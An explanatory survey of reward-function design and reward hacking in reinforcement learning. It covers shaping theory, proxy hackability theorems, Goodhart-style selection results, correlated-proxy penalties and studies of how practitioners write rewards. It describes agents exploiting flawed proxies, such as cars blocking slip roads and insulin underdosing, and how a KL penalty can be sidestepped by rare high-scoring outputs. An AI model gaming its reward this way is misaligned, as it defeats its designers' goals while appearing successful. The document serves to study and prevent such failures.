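Some ordinary goals fail the conditions. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so a standard agent takes it. Economists model caution by giving each extra unit of reward less value, for example by taking square roots. The reliable policy is then worth more, at 2.24 compared with an average of 1.66 for the gamble.

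To get the same effect in reinforcement learning, the new return would have to equal the square root of the old one. If an agent collects coins worth 1 point each, the first coin raises the square root from 0 to 1, and the second raises it only from 1 to 1.41. The new reward would have to be 1 for the first coin and 0.41 for the second, which is impossible for a Markov reward because it doesn't depend on earlier coins. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their returns differ only by a change of scale and a constant.

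Silver and colleagues nevertheless include risk-averse goals among those that a reward can represent. This doesn't really conflict with Skalse and Abate, who let the reward depend only on the present state and action. In Silver and colleagues' account, the environment issues the reward and may take the whole history into account. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case of risk aversion and conclude that adding memory to the state fixes it. The abstract *The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues from the same kinds of task, but for risk, its conclusion depends on ruling out memory, which Sutton's wording doesn't do.

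Limits on averages are harder to repair. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while dropping no more than one a day on average. In a day, it delivers 10 and drops 2 if it works fast, or delivers 6 and drops none if it works carefully. Working carefully every day is better than working fast every day, because only careful work stays within the limit. But if the robot is already going to work carefully on alternate days, it should work fast on the rest, because it then averages 8 delivered and 1 dropped, which is within the limit and better than delivering 6. So whether fast is better than careful depends on what the robot does on other days. This violates independence, one of the conditions taken from utility theory, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. Remembering more about today doesn't help, because the limit applies to an average over many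 days.

A designer with several aims can combine them in a weighted sum, as in the drone network with its terms for service, energy and collisions. Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only way to combine several rewards into one Markov reward that ranks all policies as intended. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety, and the designer judges each by its worse score, so the third is best. No pair of positive weights ranks it first. Equal weights of one half give it 4 and the others 5, and unequal weights that sum to one give one of the others more than 5.

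Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which concern what the agent *could* do. One example is always being able to return to the starting point. In any particular building, a designer can find the rooms with no way back and penalise entering them, but a reward that is correct for that building may be wrong for another. Skalse and Abate object that tailoring the reward to each building defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in places the designer hasn't mapped.

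Another worry is the requirement that preferences compare every pair of outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. A viewer might have no preference between a high, untidy flip and a low, neat one, and still have none after the neat one becomes slightly neater. If the two had been exactly equal, the viewer should now prefer the neater one. A reward function has to give each flip a number, so one must score higher or they must tie.

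### From existence to a formula

A reward function for the backflip does exist, since both the learned reward model and OpenAI's formula got a robot to flip. (Repeated flips don't need the memory that a single flip does.) The open question is how hard it is to find a good one.

Abel and colleagues developed an algorithm that takes a complete description of a finite environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and either returns a Markov reward that captures the task or correctly reports that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with the unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single action, then solves the resulting inequalities for the rewards. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

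In practice, a designer has neither input for a backflip. Anyone who could list the acceptable policies would already know how to do one. The algorithm also needs rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues proved that a version of the problem is NP-hard if rewards can only be 0 or 1, so there is probably no fast method that always works. They also found tasks for which each of several environments has a suitable reward function, but no single function works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know exactly which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a correct function, however skilled they are.

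These results suggest that existence proofs are little help to people writing rewards, because the constructions start from a description of good behaviour as detailed as the policy itself. The results don't measure how well people write rewards.

### How shaping keeps the best policy

The one-line reward for a single flip, with memory added, is easy to write but nearly useless for training, because a robot moving at random will almost never earn it. The usual remedy is reward shaping.

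The potential-based helpers from the corridor, γφ(s′) − φ(s), come from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted helpers add up to:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γφ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²φ(s₂), which the third takes away, and so on down the line. After T steps, only two terms are left:

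γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

If the episode goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, the first of these shrinks to nothing. If the episode ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to 0. Either way the helpers change the return by −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so the whole ranking of policies stays as it was, including the best one. (The condition on final states matters. If an episode could end in either of two places with different potentials, the difference would act as a prize for ending in one of them.)

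Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of helper may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a well-known example of an unsafe helper reward a year before the theorem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

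Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer but loses nothing for moving away. If it rides the bicycle in a circle with a radius of 10 metres, it gets 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away on each lap, so it earns 20 points per lap.

| | Closer earns 1 per metre, further costs nothing | Closer earns 1 per metre, further costs 1 per metre |
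| --- | --- | --- |
| Ride straight to the goal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One lap of the circle | 20 | 0 |
| 100 laps | 2,000 | 0 |

Without discounting, the circling bicycle's total reward exceeds the direct one's on the 51st lap. A prize of 100 points for arriving would only delay this to the 56th. The agent can earn even more by riding almost all the way to the goal and circling there, which earns nearly 1,000 points for the approach and 20 more for every lap.

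In the right-hand column, the helper is potential-based, with φ equal to minus the distance to the goal and γ equal to 1, so any route that returns to its starting point earns exactly 0. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to helpers that are not potential-based, and they suggest building potentials from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals already reached. The rotation term in the 2017 backflip formula is potential-based on its own, but not once it is multiplied by height, because a robot that turned backward in mid-air and forward again on the ground would gain reward overall.

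Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for agents that learn by estimating the return from each state and action, adding potential-based helper rewards has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with estimates taken from the potential φ. So φ works as the designer's first guess about how promising each state is. A good guess speeds up learning. A poor one may slow it down, but the agent corrects its estimates from experience and the best policy stays the same. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have nevertheless used simpler helper rewards that lack this guarantee.

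### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Even a small helper can do a large amount of harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds only with a small probability ε, and then arrives at an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where the reward is a large number M. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

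When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on needs about 100 steps to leave the common state each time. Its average reward per step is 0.97, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by staying in the intermediate state for ever.

Now suppose that the designer, or a reward model, gives the intermediate state some credit for being on the way to the goal. Marklund and colleagues use a twentieth of the goal's reward, which here is 5:

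| Average reward per step | Always moves on | Stays in the intermediate state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Proxy reward | 1.03 | 5 |

The agent trained on the proxy stays where it is and gets the worst possible result under the true reward. By the same arithmetic, raising the intermediate reward from −1 to just 1, rather than 5, is enough to make staying the better choice, although the goal still gives a reward of 100.

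The environment is so sensitive because the agent can't return to the goal often and can stay as long as it likes at the intermediate state, where the true reward is well below average. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments with these features, but their theorem covers only the three-state example. A potential-based helper reward would have avoided this problem because it rewards *moving* to a more promising state. With no discounting, it gives the agent nothing for staying where it is.

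Replacing the hand-written reward with human comparisons doesn't necessarily help. Someone comparing two clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if the agent hasn't achieved anything. The usual method of training a reward model assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people instead judge single moves by where they lead, then with unlimited data the reward model learns how promising each state is and uses that as the reward. They see signs of this in an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The reward model rewarded the agent for being on the way to the key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

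## Theory: when a higher score means a worse result

The circling bicycle and the Atari agent stuck on its ladder did badly because their training worked. For more training to make an agent worse by its designer's standards, three things have to be true:

- Training moves the agent towards policies with a higher proxy return.
- Some of those policies have a lower true return than others with a lower proxy return.
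- Training actually takes the agent from a truly better policy to a truly worse one.

Successful training does the first of these by definition, so the mathematics is mostly about the other two. For nearly every proxy, some change in behaviour would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Whether training makes that change depends on what the proxy gets wrong and how strongly training optimises it.

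### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a household robot can clean any combination of three rooms. Each reward function is written as three numbers, the rewards for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, so under [1, 2, 3] a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 1 + 3 = 4.

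| True reward | Proxy reward | A change that raises the proxy return but lowers the true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | None |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | From bedroom and kitchen to attic only (proxy 0 to 1, true 2 to 1) |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | None |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | From kitchen only to attic and bedroom (proxy 1 to 2, true 3 to 2.5) |

In the top row, the owner cares about all three rooms but forgets to mention the kitchen. The robot may well skip it, since cleaning it earns nothing, but a combination of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. If the owner forgets the bedroom as well, cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two.

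In the last two rows, the proxy just counts rooms. That works when the kitchen is worth 2, because any two rooms are then worth at least 2.5. It fails when the kitchen is worth 3, which is more than the attic and bedroom combined. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that details are safe to leave out if all of them together matter less than any one thing the proxy includes.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

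The two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room on some days and not others, the proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable too:

| Policy | Proxy return per day | True return per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attic and kitchen every day, bedroom on 99% of days | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| Attic and bedroom every day, kitchen never | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Moving from the upper policy to the lower one gains 0.01 on the proxy and loses 0.99 in truth.

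Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an *open* set, which roughly means that some policy's action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two unhackable rewards rank all the policies identically unless at least one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, so an agent can't learn anything from it. The only completely safe proxies are therefore trivial rewards and those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does, such as the true reward plus potential-based helpers.

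The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

return = reward₁ × visits₁ + reward₂ × visits₂ + …

The sum has one term for each combination of state and action, and "visits" is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. We can therefore draw each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. All the points with the same true return as a given policy lie on a flat surface through it, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. The proxy has its own flat surface through the same point.

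If the two surfaces cross at an angle, policies in the wedge between them score better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. An open set contains policies in every direction around the policy, so some fall inside the wedge, however thin it is. The wedge disappears only if the surfaces coincide and have the same better side. Because the return is linear, the surfaces then coincide everywhere, so the two rewards rank every policy in the same order.

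The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, which are the ones a good algorithm would end up with. This is because the set of policies within any small distance of the best proxy return also contains an open set. Both policies in the table above are within 0.01 of the best possible proxy return. The theorem also applies to policies that are almost deterministic, such as those of an agent that occasionally tries a random action.

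If the list of policies is finite, however, the wedge can fall between the points, as it does when the robot has only eight combinations of rooms. Skalse and colleagues published a proof that every finite list has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking. They construct it by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies first tie, before any pair changes places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem, which fails if all the visit counts lie on one line, as when the policies differ only in how the robot divides its time between two rooms. Any non-trivial reward then either rises or falls steadily along the line, so two such rewards rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders.

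The theorem offers a designer limited reassurance because it guarantees that a safe proxy exists, not that the one in use is safe. A neural network with adjustable action probabilities also has far more policies to choose from than a short list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that a perfect reward doesn't avoid the problem if the agent trains in an imperfect simulator. On large sets of policies, almost any error in the simulator makes some policy look better than another when it is really worse. For simulators, there is no general guarantee even when the list of policies is finite.

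### Hackable doesn't mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In their example, a robot can clean three rooms, with true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 3 and a proxy reward of 1 for each. This pair of reward functions is hackable, but a fully trained robot cleans all three rooms, which is also the best policy under the true reward. Problems arise only if training stops early or the robot has time for just two rooms.

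The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that are very good under the true reward but score badly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Training is very unlikely to find such a policy, so failing to reward it does little harm. Overestimating a policy's reward is more dangerous because training favours policies with high proxy scores. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue that proxies that give too much reward account for most known examples of reward hacking.

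Skalse and colleagues infer from their theorem that a reward for a narrow task, such as tidying a room, is always hackable with respect to a reward that captures everything people care about. But the theorem treats a difference of a thousandth of a point the same as a disaster, so this alone is a weak reason for alarm. Showing that training will do serious harm requires assumptions about the environment, the errors or the search.

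### Leaving out something that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that omit part of what a person values. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and more of each is always better. A robot increases a proxy as far as possible, but the proxy includes only some of these attributes.

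Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all equally. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, well-being is extremely hard, and the other two are in between. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Here is one possible course of training, with a starting point chosen for illustration and no attribute allowed below zero:

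| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy total | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare attention and makes worthwhile trades, so the true total rises. Because of the squares, each further point of revenue means giving up more diversity or well-being than the last. The designers end up worse off than they started, even though everything they asked for has more than doubled.

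Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under certain conditions the loss has no limit. Roughly, any big enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The person then ends up below any given level of well-being, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Diminishing returns and rising costs are enough to meet the first condition, given some technical assumptions. In the example above, the floor at zero limits the loss.

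The most questionable assumption is that the attributes compete. Leaving one out of the reward does the most harm when the agent can gain by sacrificing it. OpenAI's backflip formula left out the landing, but a robot that lands on its head probably takes longer to start its next flip, so rewarding rotation also gave the robot some reason to land well.

Two remedies also follow from the model. One is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute unchanged. Any rise in the right proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The other is for the person to keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. This works in the model if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot might waste resources, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

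Wang and colleagues propose a similar but less formal account for language models, the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, an evaluator compresses many qualities into one score, and training drifts towards whatever earns a high score most easily. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that compression doesn't have to lead to hacking, because a single number can rank answers perfectly for a particular task. The danger arises when the score ranks some answers wrongly and the search is strong enough to find them.

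### Picking the best of many by a noisy score

A score that is correct on average can still contain random errors. Picking the highest score then favours options whose scores are inflated by large errors, as well as good options. How much this matters depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get bigger. Huge errors are practically impossible in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, but in a heavy-tailed one their probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

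The following calculation illustrates the difference. Someone scores n options and picks the highest-scoring one. True quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the middle column, the score is the true quality plus an independent bell-curve error with the same standard deviation. In the right-hand column, one option in a thousand also has a glitch that adds at least 1,000 points to its score, and a glitch twice as large is only four times rarer.

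| Options to choose from | Average quality of the pick, light-tailed error | Average quality of the pick, with rare glitches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Light-tailed error makes up half of the winner's score on average, but choosing from more options still gives a better pick. With glitches, the result is nearly the same for 10 options because probably none of them has a glitch. Among 10,000 options, about ten have one. The option with the biggest glitch gets the highest score, but it is no better than one picked at random.

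In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results for someone who accepts only options above a threshold score and keeps raising the threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, the average quality of the accepted options grows without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper limit. If errors have much heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options.

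The turning point in the right-hand column comes between 100 and 200 options. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a point the "hacking threshold". It proves that, for certain ways of selecting among a model's answers, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once as selection gets stronger. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, which allows for a true reward that never falls.

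Kwa and colleagues also examined a common safeguard. When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed from those of the original model. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the model can almost avoid the penalty by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. Its average score can then be as high as you like, while the divergence is close to zero and the true quality is no better than before. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training may well find something else.

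Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones, although the results for one model on random text were ambiguous. So glitches like those in the table probably don't explain why quality has fallen in other researchers' experiments with reward models. They suspect that the errors in those experiments depend on quality.

Selecting for a high score can fail even without heavy-tailed errors if the error depends on an option's true quality. In a variant of one of their examples, the score is exact for options with quality below −1 or above 1, but has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. An option that scores above 10 is then almost always a middling one with a large positive error, because options whose quality is above 10 are much rarer. However high the threshold, selection can't raise the average quality above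 about 1.

Selecting for a high score can also give a worse result than not selecting. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs an example of the strong law in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst options. Without selection, the goal averages 1. By the paper's formula, among options scoring above 20, it averages about 0.05 for one heavy-tailed error and 0.0025 for another whose tail is somewhat lighter. A lighter tail isn't always safer, because in this example it makes a large error an even stronger sign of a bad option.

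Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a "benign" case, which covers the middle column of the table. Among the very highest scorers, the score is almost useless for telling which is better, yet the group as a whole keeps improving as the cutoff rises. Someone who checked only whether the score still predicted quality among the top options would wrongly conclude that selection had stopped helping.

### Why the true reward often rises before it falls

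Selecting from a list leaves out how training moves from one policy to the next. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the same picture of policies as points. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and the angle between two rewards measures how much they differ. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a face, then along that face in a direction that still increases the proxy reward.

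For instance, a robot divides its day between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the bathroom and waiting. A full day in the kitchen is truly worth 1 and a full day in the bathroom 2, but the designer has swapped the two numbers. The robot starts by choosing at random, and always changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| | Kitchen | Bathroom | Waiting | Proxy return | True return |
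| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No more waiting | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the robot replaces waiting with cleaning the kitchen, which raises both the proxy and the true return. When it has no waiting time left, it can raise the proxy only by taking time from cleaning the bathroom, which lowers the true return. The proxy was wrong all along, but its error did no harm while the robot still had waiting time to replace.

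If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts away from the faces, the true return always rises at first. It may start to fall each time training reaches a new face, and this risk grows as training continues. An early rise in the true return is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to keep optimising the proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. Some of their proxies were nearly correct, while others were unrelated to the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 tests, the true return rose and then fell. This suggests that the pattern can occur without a specially built example. The percentage depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real projects fail.

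They also derived a rule for when to stop training. As training continues, each further change in behaviour raises the proxy reward by less. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. In the kitchen example the angle is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 87% of the steepest rate. The robot gains at 100% of that rate while it replaces waiting time and at 50% once it starts taking time from the bathroom, so the rule stops it at the best point on its path.

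In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return. It also lost a lot of reward, on average between 10% and 44% depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the permitted angle might fall. The designer also has to know an upper limit on the angle, and if that limit is too low, the protection can fail completely.

### Proxies that work only for familiar behaviour

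If nearly every useful proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable doesn't help to tell good proxies from bad ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a less demanding definition. Designers usually choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking something that goes with success there. The paper therefore requires only that the proxy and the true reward correlate across the situations that arise under some *reference policy*, such as normal human driving. They define reward hacking as what happens when an agent trained on the proxy ends up with a lower true return than the reference policy.

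In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everyone's journey time. The cars are rewarded for a proxy, average speed, which goes with shorter journey times in normal traffic. The trained cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely and average speed goes up, but the drivers stuck on the slip roads never arrive.

Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so the correlation in normal traffic gives no information about what happens when they do. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound that takes this into account:

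true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and in units of the rewards' standard deviations under it, and r is the correlation. D is the *chi-squared divergence*, which is 0 if the new policy visits the same situations equally often and grows very quickly if it frequently visits situations that used to be rare. (The bound doesn't apply if it visits any that never occurred at all.)

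With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and D = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If D is 4 instead, the bound falls to −0.25, so the agent may have made things worse. If blocked slip roads make up one in a million situations in normal traffic but half of all situations under the new policy, D is about 250,000, and the proxy would have to rise by more than 300 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

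This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for visiting unfamiliar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tried it in five environments, most of which came from earlier work on reward hacking. In all five, training on the proxy alone gave a worse result than the reference policy. Two of them show how large the effect can be (numbers closer to zero are better):

| True return, in thousands | Traffic | Insulin dosing |
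| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

The usual penalty for language models compares the *actions* of the new policy with those of the reference policy. In the insulin task, training with this penalty didn't produce a better policy than the reference. Small changes in action can add up. If a policy gives slightly less insulin each time to save money, its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar eventually goes far outside the healthy range. Comparing the situations that the two policies reach detects this.

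The table somewhat overstates how well the methods would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. Their definition of hacking also depends on the choice of reference policy, so an agent that exploits a loophole but still does better than a poor reference policy doesn't count as hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, so success depends less on any one proxy being right.

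### Does the agent have to want the reward?

A common objection to arguments of this kind is that agents don't try to get reward. Alex Turner made it in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever produced it during training. A trained agent needn't have any notion of reward, let alone want it, just as a dog trained with biscuits may come to like sitting for its own sake.

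This is right about the mechanism, but the theorems above don't assume that agents want anything. They concern which policies score higher and which ones training or selection keeps. The 10,000 options in the table had no desires, and the glitch still scored highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point about language models, arguing that repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs can make an evaluator's errors common even if the optimiser doesn't represent the evaluator's weakness.

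The objection does have some force against results that assume training finds the best policy under the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually maximises the proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable only if an *optimal* policy for it does worse than the reference policy. Real training strengthens only behaviour the agent has tried. If the robot in the buggy corridor never pushes against the wall, training can't make it do so more often. Skalse and colleagues avoid this assumption by allowing for any path through the space of policies. For the same reason, they can conclude only that harm is possible.

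*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines the path that training takes under a common family of methods. Suppose a model's answers score 0.2 on average at the start, the best answer scores 1, and a bad answer wrongly scores 0.6. Because 0.6 is above average, training can make the bad answer more likely at first, and the model may then stay near it for a long time. The error is harmful even though the best answer still has the highest score. A model that went straight for the highest score would ignore the bad answer, so the example fits Turner's picture of reward as reinforcement better than the picture of an agent aiming for the maximum.

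The theorems can't be used to predict what a trained agent would do if it could take control of its own reward. Two agents that behave identically in training have the same visit counts and return, even if one is pursuing a high score and the other has only learned habits that happened to earn one.

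## Surveys and observation of people who write rewards

The theorems don't cover how well people write reward functions in practice, but a few researchers have studied this by surveying practitioners, watching them work and auditing the rewards they publish. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at the results, changed the reward and trained again.

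Fifteen of the 24 designers had started from a reward function that someone else had written, and only ten from a performance objective for the task (they could give several answers). Eighteen judged the reward by watching the trained agent. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because it had exploited a loophole. That last figure counts only loopholes that the designers noticed and reported, so it doesn't measure how often rewards have them.

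Companies that train language models seem to work similarly. The research organisation Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training environments for them. The interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking as a key sign of quality, and said achieving it took extensive revision.

### Four numbers for a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues used a small game called Hungry Thirsty to see what designers do as well as what they report. An agent moves around a walled grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true return is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

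Thirty people from four American universities had an hour each to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. Most were doctoral students, and all had either worked on reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. They talked aloud as they worked. Their reward functions had four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One participant wanted to give the highest reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest for being both, and thought avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger:

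| State | Participant's reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids used. The independent calculation below covers an average trip on which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, and assumes that an agent that keeps drinking never gets thirsty.

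| Behaviour | Steps | Participant's reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 8.65 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Whole trip** | 29 | 2.65 | 10 |
| **Drink for 29 steps instead** | 29 | 8.7 | 0 |

This is also a lucky trip, because the agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty only 39% of the time. Lowering the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't fix the reward either, because the agent loses so much reward on the walk back that the trip would then earn −0.35, while drinking would earn 0.

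The participant had scored how good each state is at a given moment. But the algorithm adds up the scores over time, so a mediocre state the agent can stay in may earn more than an excellent one it can reach only by passing through bad ones. Booth and colleagues found this momentary scoring in 83% of the sessions and consider it the main cause of faulty rewards. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, since the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. Yet Booth and colleagues report that the same person's reward function gives 0.5 for that state.

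### How many rewards failed

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the policy that maximised the reward did not feed the agent as much as possible. Most of these rewards failed only in some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. The game placed the food and water at random for each new agent, so some participants may never have seen their reward fail.

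Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each reward directly, so a weak learning algorithm can't explain these failures. A vague goal can't explain them either, because the participants knew the true reward and could watch a graph of it during training. They could also have used it for training, since all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added helper rewards.

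The 53% figure is still a poor estimate of how often professional projects fail. The participants worked alone for an hour on an unfamiliar game, and a team with weeks to test would probably have caught some of the mistakes. But rewards for most real tasks need more than four numbers, and their designers rarely have a graph of the true reward to check against.

### Fitting the reward to the algorithm

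People who design a reward by trial and error can also *overfit* it, making it suit one algorithm and its settings but work less well with others. Booth and colleagues tested how much the settings matter using 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, after removing some that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained agents on each reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns to predict the return from each action, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again.

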